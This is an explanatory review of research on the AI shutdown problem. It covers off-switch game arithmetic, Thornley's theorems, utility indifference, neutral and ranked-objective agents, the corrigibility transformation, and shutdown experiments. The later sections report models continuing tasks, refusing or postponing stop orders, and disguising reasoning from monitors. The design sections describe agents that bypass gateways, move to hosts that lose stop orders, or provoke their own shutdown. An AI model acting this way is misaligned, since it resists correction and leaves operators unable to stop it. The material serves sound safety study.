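This exceeds 4 only if e is below one third. If e is higher, the agent serves the furniture maker better by acting alone. The paper's own model of human error favours waiting more, because mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With its error parameter set to 10, the manager would wrongly stop the good order 27 per cent of the time but allow the bad one only 12 per cent, and waiting would be worth about 5.4. The paper's example of an overseer who should not have an off-switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

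An agent that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from waiting. If it is sure that the order is worth 10, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the manager's chance of error. That is less than acting is worth unless the manager never errs. Even then, the two options tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer keeping the switch.

The argument also assumes that whether the agent is stopped depends on how good its action is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human decision with lightning, which is as likely to interrupt a good action as a bad one. A lease that expires because a cable has failed is more like lightning than a human order. In the earlier example, a one-minute lease caused about 24 false halts a year, and an agent that values its work only loses from each one. Reducing false halts therefore also weakens the agent's incentive to avoid the lease mechanism.

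The game covers a single decision, and the human is the agent's only source of information about what is good. The paper concedes that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide. Designers also can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less useful work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side know things that the other does not, and finds that giving either side more information can make the AI wait for the human's decision more or less often. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) identifies a larger assumption, that the agent already tries to serve a human's interests. Building such an agent remains a difficult open problem.

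### When the stop order gets lost

In the original game, an order to stop always arrives. The following extension, which is an illustration and not a published result, drops that assumption. Suppose the network loses a stop order with probability q, and the agent goes ahead if it hears nothing. A perfectly informed manager still tries to stop the bad order, but the agent sometimes places it anyway. Waiting is then worth:

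8 − 0.2 × 20 × q = 8 − 4q

Repairing the stop path is therefore worth 4q to the agent, or €1,000 per decision of this kind if the path loses one stop order in four. An agent that served the furniture maker's interests would spend up to that amount on the repair, and would certainly report the fault if reporting were free.

The value the agent places on the repair depends on how likely it thinks its order is to be bad. The 4 in the formula is that estimated chance, 0.2, multiplied by the loss of 20. An agent that puts the chance at 0.02 values the repair at only 0.4q, even if the real risk is unchanged, and an agent that is certain its order is good gives the repair no value.

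Human error also reduces the repair's value. If the manager errs with probability e, the repair is worth 4q × (1 − 3e). This reaches zero when e is one third, the same point at which the agent no longer benefits from waiting. At higher error rates, the agent would do better with the path broken.

The same arithmetic applies when an agent chooses where to run. Suppose host X loses 1 per cent of stop orders and host Y loses 10 per cent. With a perfect manager, moving from X to Y costs the agent 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, or €360 per decision. The agent will move if Y is cheaper by more than that, even though it has no objection to being stopped. An agent certain of its goal would move to save one euro. Neither agent tampers with anything, but either move leaves the furniture maker with a less dependable stop.

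A stop that fails closed changes these incentives. Suppose the agent may place an order only after an approval arrives, and the network loses approvals with probability q. With a perfect manager, waiting is now worth 8 − 8q, so a repair is worth twice as much as before, because the agent misses a good order whenever an approval is lost. Even an agent that is certain of its goal would want the connection to work, but it would value a way around the gateway just as highly. An uncertain agent would also gain from bypassing the gateway if q exceeded one half, because waiting would then be worth less than the 4 it gets by acting alone. A lease therefore gives the agent a reason to maintain the connection, provided the connection is fairly reliable and the gateway has no gaps.

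### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems describe how agents behave if their preferences meet certain conditions. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button, a designer has to give it preferences that violate at least one of those conditions.

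| Condition | Meaning | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Adding other options does not change the agent's preference between two prospects | All three theorems |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | All three |
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two prospects, or is exactly indifferent between them | Second, third |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what will follow each action and judges the action accordingly | First |
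| Better chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A instead of B | First |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Apart from its results, tampering makes no difference to the agent | First |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects changes nothing | First |
| Pareto indifference | Two histories are equally good if they have the same score at each step and the same shutdown time | Third |
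| Patience | The agent will give up some score now for enough extra score later | Third |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and that loses nothing by tampering. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

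An agent with no preference about the button would avoid both, but the Second Theorem shows that this is hard to achieve in a useful agent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and always prefers to discover more of them when two runs are equally long. Suppose a short run and a long run can each yield from zero to five facts, which gives 36 short-long pairs. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. Each of the six short runs can therefore match at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run to the other and so has a reason to affect the button.

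The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes tamper even when doing so takes time or money, as it usually does. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, and gains nothing from an extra period in which it discovers none. It will then give up the 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown before the next period. More patient agents will give up more, and less patient ones are generally less useful.

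### Nayebi's result on a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers an agent that receives a numerical reward at each step and maximises the total, with later rewards counting for less. The result concerns a class of decision problems that contain three things:

- an off action, after which the agent receives zero reward forever;
- a tampering action that permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice the largest normal one;
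- catastrophic states that people consider bad but that still earn the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a utility function across this class. In an invented example, normal work earns a reward of at most 10 a step. During a catastrophe, staying on earns 1 a step and switching off earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to resist the switch when people most need it. Tampering earns more than 20 a step for as long as the agent runs. That is more than honest work can earn, and it gives the agent another reason to stay on.

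The proof doesn't apply to an agent that can't alter its reward, or whose reward correctly penalises catastrophes, so it doesn't show that every agent with a single reward will resist shutdown. A deployed language model also usually receives no reward, because developers apply rewards during training. The proof mainly gives developers a reason not to rely on one number to cover both the task and the off-switch. Nayebi instead proposes ranking several separate rewards.

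### Doubts about the premises

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether these arguments support the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut it down. That claim depends on how an agent would respond if its actions would lead to catastrophe and someone asked it to stop, and resistance during a harmless exercise is weak evidence of that. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since people might welcome an agent that encouraged them to stop it before a disaster.

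Thorstad objects that the instrumental argument generalizes too quickly from one of an agent's goals to its goals as a whole. An agent may want both to finish a task and to respect people's wishes, and staying on could serve the first aim but defeat the second. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the things an agent might want. The conclusion that it would resist shutdown even if resisting led to catastrophe therefore requires assuming that it cares little about people or ranks something else far above them.

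The philosopher Gallow, whom Clark quotes, doubts that random desires favour survival, and would not give "better than even odds" to an agent's choices promoting it. Clark answers that if an agent's goal takes time, shutting the agent down early reduces what it achieves, whatever other goals it might have had. But Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive and not its strength, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do.

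Thorstad objects to Thornley with the example of a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. On this view, the First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. It also changes the choice itself, because an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it blocked a shutdown that someone requested. Such an agent violates the condition that tampering makes no difference to it. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of that and still heed an emphatic warning.

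This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from the theorems, but it is less reassuring for an operator. The furniture maker needs to stop its agent over ordinary mistakes, and Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. More importantly, the objection applies only if the shutdown request reaches the agent. If the stop path has failed, the agent receives neither new evidence nor an order to respect. The behaviour that matters came earlier, when the agent found the expired password or chose a host. The paper doesn't address that behaviour because Thorstad sets aside the repair and preservation of safety measures.

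### Whether training could make deference last

Thorstad also challenges a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in the situations it met during training. This leaves its behaviour in new situations almost unconstrained. They can turn any function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, the agent very probably avoids shutdown.

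Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. A person who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because general lessons about theft apply. Language models also generalise from training to new cases, and one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model could learn from past shutdown requests to honour new ones, especially urgent requests that come with good reasons. Training could then make deference stable without covering every possible off-switch.

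Hudson agrees that training has largely succeeded in making models behave as developers want, but notes that it relies on models either accepting changes or being unable to resist them. Hudson treats shutdown as a kind of goal update, since both stop the agent from pursuing its present goal. A model with a half-learned goal may already have a reason to protect that goal from further training, which suggests that deference would need to take hold before the model is capable enough to resist correction.

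Thornley argues that a trained aversion to tampering might fail because it is too narrow or too weak. If a developer rewards an agent for not blocking a person's way to the button, the agent might learn to avoid only that. It could still mislead the person, build a decoy button or enlist another agent to do the blocking. A weak aversion could give way when the agent meets an opportunity much larger than any in training. Thornley wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell which lesson a model had learned, or how strongly. Thornley and Thorstad therefore disagree largely about how far training generalises, which experiments can test. Thorstad accepts that models may currently see too few shutdown requests in training and that more would make them safer.

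More requests would not necessarily teach an agent to look after its stop path. Nobody gives an order when a password expires or a cheaper host with worse controls becomes available, so an agent could learn to obey every order and still neglect its stop path in both cases. To get the behaviour that Soares and colleagues describe, a developer would have to include such cases in training and reward the agent for reporting a fault, even when the report leads someone to halt its work.

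## Can an AI system be designed to keep its own off-switch working?

Most proposals for AI agents that accept shutdown focus on whether the agent obeys a stop command. The furniture maker also needs its agent to keep the stop path working when the agent moves work to another provider, and it needs any sub-agents to stop too. Researchers have made good progress on obedience and some on sub-agents, but hardly any of their designs give an agent a reason to repair its own off-switch.

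### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it has turned against humanity. This arrangement doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

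Soares and colleagues studied a version for a shutdown button, which is the self-adjusting correction mentioned earlier. Suppose an agent expects a score of N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does, and the chance of a press is p. The designer adds N − S to the score for shutting down. The agent's expected score is then:

(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N

The chance of a press no longer counts in the agent's calculation, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. But whether the switch works no longer counts either, because N covers only the cases in which nobody presses it. If the purchasing agent spends one euro repairing its stop path, N falls by one euro's worth and nothing offsets the loss. If it moves from host X in the earlier example to host Y, where more stop orders get lost, any saving raises N, so it will move to save even one euro.

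Such an agent acts as if it were certain nobody would ever shut it down. For example, it might pay for a year's timber storage on the morning the manager plans to retire it.

Indifference can also give an agent a reason to get itself stopped. Suppose the purchasing agent will learn tomorrow whether timber prices have risen or fallen, and each is equally likely. It expects 20 points if they have fallen and none if they have risen, so N is 10. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever prices have risen, the button stays unpressed only when prices have fallen, and N becomes 20. The agent's expected score doubles, but the factory is no better off. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

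Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* requires that the AI want to preserve the button, and calls utility indifference an open problem. Nayebi adds that indifference doesn't ensure that an agent is honest or that the agents it creates will also be obedient.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions if they repeatedly reduce its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm.

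Suppose the purchasing agent learns from experience and can order timber by email or through a supplier's portal. An email order earns it 7 points. A portal order earns 10, but the manager watches the portal and forces the agent to cancel half of its orders there, and a cancelled order earns nothing. An algorithm called Sarsa values each step by what the agent did next. It values the portal at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent switches to email, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values each step by the best action available next, even if the agent didn't take it. It values the portal at 10, so the agent keeps using the portal.

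Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so. They extended the result to ideal learners that no real computer could run. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the aim is for an agent to learn how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

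The result assumes that people can force a halt, so it doesn't help when the stop path is broken. Hudson points out that it also requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. An agent using such a description can't represent its stop signal, so it can't look after the equipment that carries the signal.

Sub-agents cause further trouble because agents can learn from each other's interruptions. If people often halt the varnish sub-agent on one server, the purchasing agent may learn to avoid that server. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the 2016 definition doesn't naturally extend to several learners, and proposed a different one. The 2016 result also doesn't automatically carry over to language models, because developers often train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the model actually took.

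### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The theorems described earlier show that an agent that can rank any two outcomes will usually care about when it shuts down. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents that can't rank every pair. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The agent prefers some runs to others that last equally long before shutdown, but has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. In Thornley's definition, an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

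People have gaps like this in their preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

Thornley illustrates the effect with a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent can either allow a shutdown or resist it with effort that could have made one paperclip.

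| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because it compares the options within each column, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns.

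The general proof has three main steps. A competent agent never treats any run length as impossible, so resisting shutdown can change how likely each length is, but not which lengths are possible. An agent with no preference between lengths won't give up resources to make one length more likely, and Thornley calls such an agent neutral. Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal, so a neutral agent won't resist.

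Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this behaviour. An agent plays the same small game 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and each time it can press a button to make the game last longer. The reward for collecting a coin is:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a game of the length it chose. The current round is i, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long game in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, another long game earns 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the basic reward, while a short game earns about 123 per cent. The agent doesn't remember its choices, so it can't alternate on purpose. It does best by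 choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

In games they had not seen, agents trained this way scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness that reaches 1 when an agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths. Conventionally trained agents scored 0. The agents trained this way also collected 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the conventional agents. The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. Given 1,000 new prompts, the model chose the long game 436 times, and it always chose the best coin for the length.

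In a final test, closer to real shutdown resistance, the language model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which would reduce human oversight. The conventionally trained model did so in 91 per cent of 100 prompts, and the new one in 47 per cent. This is an improvement, but a model that chose at random between a longer run and a shorter one would do about the same. Thornley anticipated this worry and argues that a competent agent would reliably allow shutdown, because in the real world it can only change the odds of each run length. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this claim.

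### Objections to neutral agents

Thornley accepts that a neutral agent can be reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It has a 99 per cent chance of staying on to earn another $100 if it works, but only a 1 per cent chance if it steals. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent stays on, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal. Hudson objects that the agent also treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

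Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for it. In the coin games, a neutral agent chooses the shorter game about half the time, however many coins the longer one offers, so its loss has no upper limit. The criticism is fair for these games, where the agent chooses the length directly. Thornley expects a deployed agent to do better because it would act as if it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown. Similarly, a person who believed they couldn't affect their chance of dying would still save money and make plans.

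A less discussed drawback for an operator is that a neutral agent never gives up anything to repair a stop path, because the repair mainly makes an early shutdown more likely. For the same reason, it would choose host Y over host X to save one euro. Thornley sets aside the repair of safety measures, so this isn't a flaw in the proof, but it makes the proof less useful to the furniture maker.

Leases create another difficulty because they expire without sending a signal. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a neutral robot will still take care not to be hit by a car. Under that definition, the agent might treat a lease's expiry as an injury and use resources to avoid it, either by maintaining the connection or by getting around the gateway. A developer could count expiry as shutdown during training, but the agent would then have no reason to maintain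 the connection.

Thornley is more hopeful about sub-agents. A copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, and turning it into a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably take a training process that people could notice. This argument is weaker for the purchasing agent, which could start a sub-agent on company B's model without training anything. An agent might also block a stop by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only off-button. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to stop the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

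### Ranked objectives

Nayebi proposes replacing a single reward with five separate scores. From highest to lowest priority, they cover deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum. Access to the switch ranks above the task because otherwise a profitable enough order would justify disabling the switch.

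Nayebi first proves that this works in a single round of the off-switch game. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch working and tell the truth. This holds whatever the human and the agent each know, which avoids the problem that extra information can make an agent less willing to wait.

Developers would have to train the scores, and training leaves errors. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of failure that results. For illustration, take weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. These meet the theorem's conditions if the task score runs from −1 to 1 and an irreversible action always incurs the full penalty. If the trained total is wrong by at most 0.01 and the agent's planning loses another 0.01, the limit is:

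(1/3 + 1/3 + 1) × (0.01 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.083

So the chance of failure is at most about 8 per cent per decision. The true figure could be much lower, but a guarantee this loose is of little use for an agent that places ten orders a minute.

The same weights show how the agent might treat its stop path. In the single-round version, the agent loses points in proportion to any change in the chance that the switch works. Moving from host X to host Y lowers that chance from 99 to 90 per cent, so the agent loses 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 points. If the saving raised the task score by a full point, the agent would probably move. The single-round theorem doesn't rule this out, because its game doesn't include a choice of host.

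The formula discourages repair even more, because it penalises a change in either direction. An agent that raised the switch's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent would also lose 0.45 points, so it would score higher by leaving a faulty switch alone. A designer could correct this by rewarding the agent for the switch's reliability.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued in 2025 that safe shutdown requires a stricter kind of priority, called non-Archimedean, in which no gain on a lower objective can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. If the switch's reliability had this priority, the agent would not move to host Y, however much its lower objectives would benefit. But it might also devote unlimited resources to tiny improvements in the switch, so a designer would need to set a level of reliability that counts as good enough.

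Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, again with a limit on the chance of failure. But if an attacker could have made any change to an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever violate the safety requirements. Nayebi proves this by showing that such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will ever finish. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible, however.

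### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's transformation is meant to avoid the earlier problem of a penalty or reward leading an agent to block or provoke a shutdown request. It lets the agent refuse any stop without penalty, so the agent has no reason to make the extra effort of disabling the stop path. The agent's new goal scores each action by how well things would go if the agent refused to stop, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent picks the action with the best immediate score, so it has no reason to protect its ability to pursue the goal later.

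Suppose the bonus is 0.1, and the purchasing agent expects 10 points if it orders at once and refuses stops, but 6 if it orders at once and accepts them. If it disables the stop path first, which takes some effort, it earns 9 whether it accepts or refuses stops.

| | Original goal, refuses stops | Original goal, accepts stops | New goal, refuses stops | New goal, accepts stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
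| Order at once | **10** | 6 | 10 | **10.1** |
| Disable the stop path, then order | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best by ordering under either goal, but the new goal changes its best response to a stop from refusing to accepting.

This depends on interference having some downside for the agent. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage ways of blocking a stop that have no downside, and advises developers to make sure any disruption has at least a slight one. That can be hard when providers set the prices, as the choice of host shows. Host Y weakens the stop path but saves money. The new goal includes the saving but not the lost stop orders, so the agent moves to Y and has no reason to pay for a repair.

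The method handles sub-agents better, because Hudson provides an extension that passes the new goal on to any agents the original agent creates. In early experiments, the transformation produced the intended behaviour in simple grid games. In language models, a prompt alone greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

### Shutdown as a goal

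An agent that wanted to be shut down would have a strong reason to keep its off-switch working. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one model of such an agent, which gets a negative reward for every step it runs and zero once it is off. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

To get work out of an agent whose goal is to be shut down, people have to control the off-button and press it only after the agent has done its job. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes this arrangement as a tripwire, because an AI that works out how to escape human control will switch itself off and do no further harm.

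The arrangement relies on the job being the agent's easiest route to shutdown. Otherwise the agent may provoke people into switching it off, the danger described earlier. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious, but it could be for a business. The purchasing agent could get itself halted within minutes by ordering ten times too much timber, while doing the job would take a month of careful buying.

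The agent would probably report an expired administrator password, because the manager might need that password to switch the agent off. But it would have no incentive to make sure its sub-agents stopped. It might even start a few troublesome sub-agents to attract the manager's attention.

### Making repair part of the job

The proposals differ most in how they would treat repairs and sub-agents.

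| Proposal | Obeys a stop | Keeps the stop path in repair | Sub-agents obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, but may arrange stops after bad news | No | No reason to ensure it |
| Safe interruptibility | People force the halt, and the agent doesn't learn to avoid it | Not covered | Needs a different definition |
| Equal-length preferences | Yes, if resisting has a cost | No | Copies should; other models may not |
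| Ranked objectives | Proved for one round, with a limit on failures over many | Discourages damage, but also repair | Failures have a proved limit |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes, if interfering has a cost | No | Yes, with an extension |
| Shutdown as a goal | Yes, and may provoke stops | Yes, for its own | No reason to ensure it |

A developer could partly close this gap by making maintenance of the off-switch part of the agent's ordinary task. Thornley's method allows almost any preference between runs of equal length, so a developer could train a neutral agent to prefer runs in which it reports a faulty stop path. Hudson's transformation works on almost any starting goal, so that goal could include the same duty. The developer should reward accurate reports, because an agent rewarded for the number of faults it finds or fixes could increase its reward by causing faults.

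The operator can also limit which hosts the agent can use. The furniture maker could keep a list of servers where its stop has worked in a drill, and set the gateway to refuse calls from any other server. The agent could still look for the cheapest server on the list, but it couldn't save money by moving to one where stop orders get lost.

### What model providers train for

Anthropic and OpenAI rely largely on written principles that they use to train their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally puts safety ahead of Claude's other aims, though Claude is meant to weigh them together rather than rank them strictly. Claude should not undermine the ability of the people legitimately responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. It may object openly and refuse to take part in a task it finds wrong, but it should not resist by lying, sabotage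 or copying itself elsewhere. If someone has stolen the model, or Anthropic itself is behaving very badly, Claude should withdraw its help, but these limits still apply and it should not resist being shut down.

Under the constitution, Claude can also bring long-running work to an orderly close, or seek someone's attention, if it notices that the work is continuing without any human being aware of it. This comes much closer than obedience alone to looking after a stop path, but it doesn't require Claude to test or repair one.

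The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar models from pursuing self-preservation, evading shutdown or gathering resources as goals of their own. A model working with a high degree of autonomy must have an agreed scope that includes a "shutdown timer", a time or condition at which it stops all activity unless someone approves a new scope. The timer resembles a lease, so an operator would still need the gateway to enforce the expiry.

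Both companies put themselves above their customers when instructions conflict. Under Anthropic's constitution, the company's official decision-making processes have the final say if the parties disagree about safety. OpenAI's chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then the developer who builds on the model, then the user. If company A ordered a halt and the furniture maker told its agent to continue, a model following either document should stop. The model should normally also stop if the furniture maker ordered the halt, since stopping rarely conflicts with a provider's rules.

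The model also has to identify who sent the order. Anthropic's constitution advises Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, but less wary of requests to be more cautious. This makes a genuine stop order easier to deliver, and probably a forged one too. An operator could sign its stop orders so that the agent can check them, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents carried on even after confirming the signature.

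## Do current AI models accept being shut down?

Most current models stop when an operator tells them to. Their reliability depends on the model, the wording of the order and whether the model can check who sent it. In a broad recent test, Biyani and colleagues gave seven models a way to verify stop orders. The models disobeyed between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the orders, depending on the kind of work. When the orders arrived as plain text, one model disobeyed almost half of them on one set of tasks.

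### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

An earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found much more resistance. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a notice that using the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which required interfering with the shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

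Nobody had told these models that stopping mattered more than the maths. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

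Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further by telling three leading models that they could shut themselves down by asking for the next problem. The models no longer resisted. They also didn't resist when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, so the result suggests that much of the original behaviour came from unclear instructions.

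Thorstad adds that the experiment covered only one task and that the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Newer models have replaced o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so their resistance rates are no guide to the models an operator would rent today. The prompt's effect is more likely to still matter. A few words in the prompt took Grok 4 from resisting most shutdowns to resisting almost none, and an operator writing a prompt about buying timber may not think to include them.

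### Turning ordinary work into a shutdown test

Biyani and colleagues developed ShutdownMod, a method that can turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test, without anyone having to invent a scenario. They cut the recording at some point, insert an order to stop, and give the shortened history to the model they want to test to see what it does next.

The study used 50 recordings from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains real software faults to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line jobs, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with a programming agent. The study inserted each of six orders to stop at ten points in every recording. One order just said to stop, another announced an emergency halt by a human overseer, and the others cited a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a computing budget that was 95 per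 cent spent. With seven models, this came to 63,000 tests.

The instructions also named a trusted operator, identified by a cryptographic key, and allowed the model to stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or ask for a check of the order's signature before deciding. The table gives the percentage of orders that each model disobeyed by postponing, refusing or continuing with the task. It also gives results from a smaller set of runs in which the same six orders came with no trusted operator and no signature.

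| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, plain text | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, plain text | SWE-chat, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
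| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Models obeyed signed stop orders much more often than plain ones in almost every case. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 obeyed every signed order but disobeyed nearly a quarter of the plain ones. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the signature, because the signed version also included advance warning that a stop order might come and instructions on whom to trust. That warning may have helped even when the model never checked the signature. Either way, an operator can get the benefit by adding a paragraph of instructions and a signing key.

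Software that watches for an agent to announce that it won't stop would miss most disobedience. In the plain-text runs, the agent kept working without registering a refusal or postponement in 77 per cent of disobedient responses. Even with signed orders, explicit refusals and postponements made up only 17 per cent of the disobedience on SWE-bench and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

### How far to trust the small numbers

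The lowest rates depend on details of the scoring. In 18.5 per cent of the disobedient SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Leaving these out would lower the overall SWE-chat rate from 1.4 to about 1.1 per cent. On Terminal-Bench, a response could count as continuing the task even if the model only told the terminal to wait. The researchers also excluded 2.4 per cent of the saved Terminal-Bench responses because of a formatting error that some models made more often than others.

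The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because the roughly 3,000 orders each model faced on SWE-chat came from only 50 sessions. A model that never disobeys in 50 independent sessions could still disobey at least once in as many as 6 per cent of sessions, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Small rates of noncompliance also add up when an agent has sub-agents. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent has three sub-agents, all four receive the same shutdown order, and each responds independently. At GPT-5.6-Sol's rate for signed orders on Terminal-Bench, the chance that at least one keeps working is 1 − 0.997⁴, or 1.2 per cent. At Qwen's rate it is 1 − 0.883⁴, or 39 per cent. These rates come from software work, not purchasing, so the real figures could be quite different.

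The researchers blocked the agents' task commands and recorded only what each model proposed to do, without carrying out an actual shutdown. They point out that a model choosing to stop in its reply doesn't establish that the program would have stayed stopped. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending the shutdown order would also have passed.

### Why some agents carried on

Biyani and colleagues used a separate model to classify each disobedient response by its stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion that the order was fake, at 39 per cent. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that could have shown whether the order was real. In 12 to 26 per cent of responses, depending on the source of the recordings, the reason was that the task took priority over the order. On SWE-bench, 14 per cent of responses cited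 the work being nearly finished, and just over half gave no reason.

Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline. Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", although the message had told it to stop immediately. Of the six plain-text orders, models disobeyed this one most often, 21 per cent of the time on SWE-bench and 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

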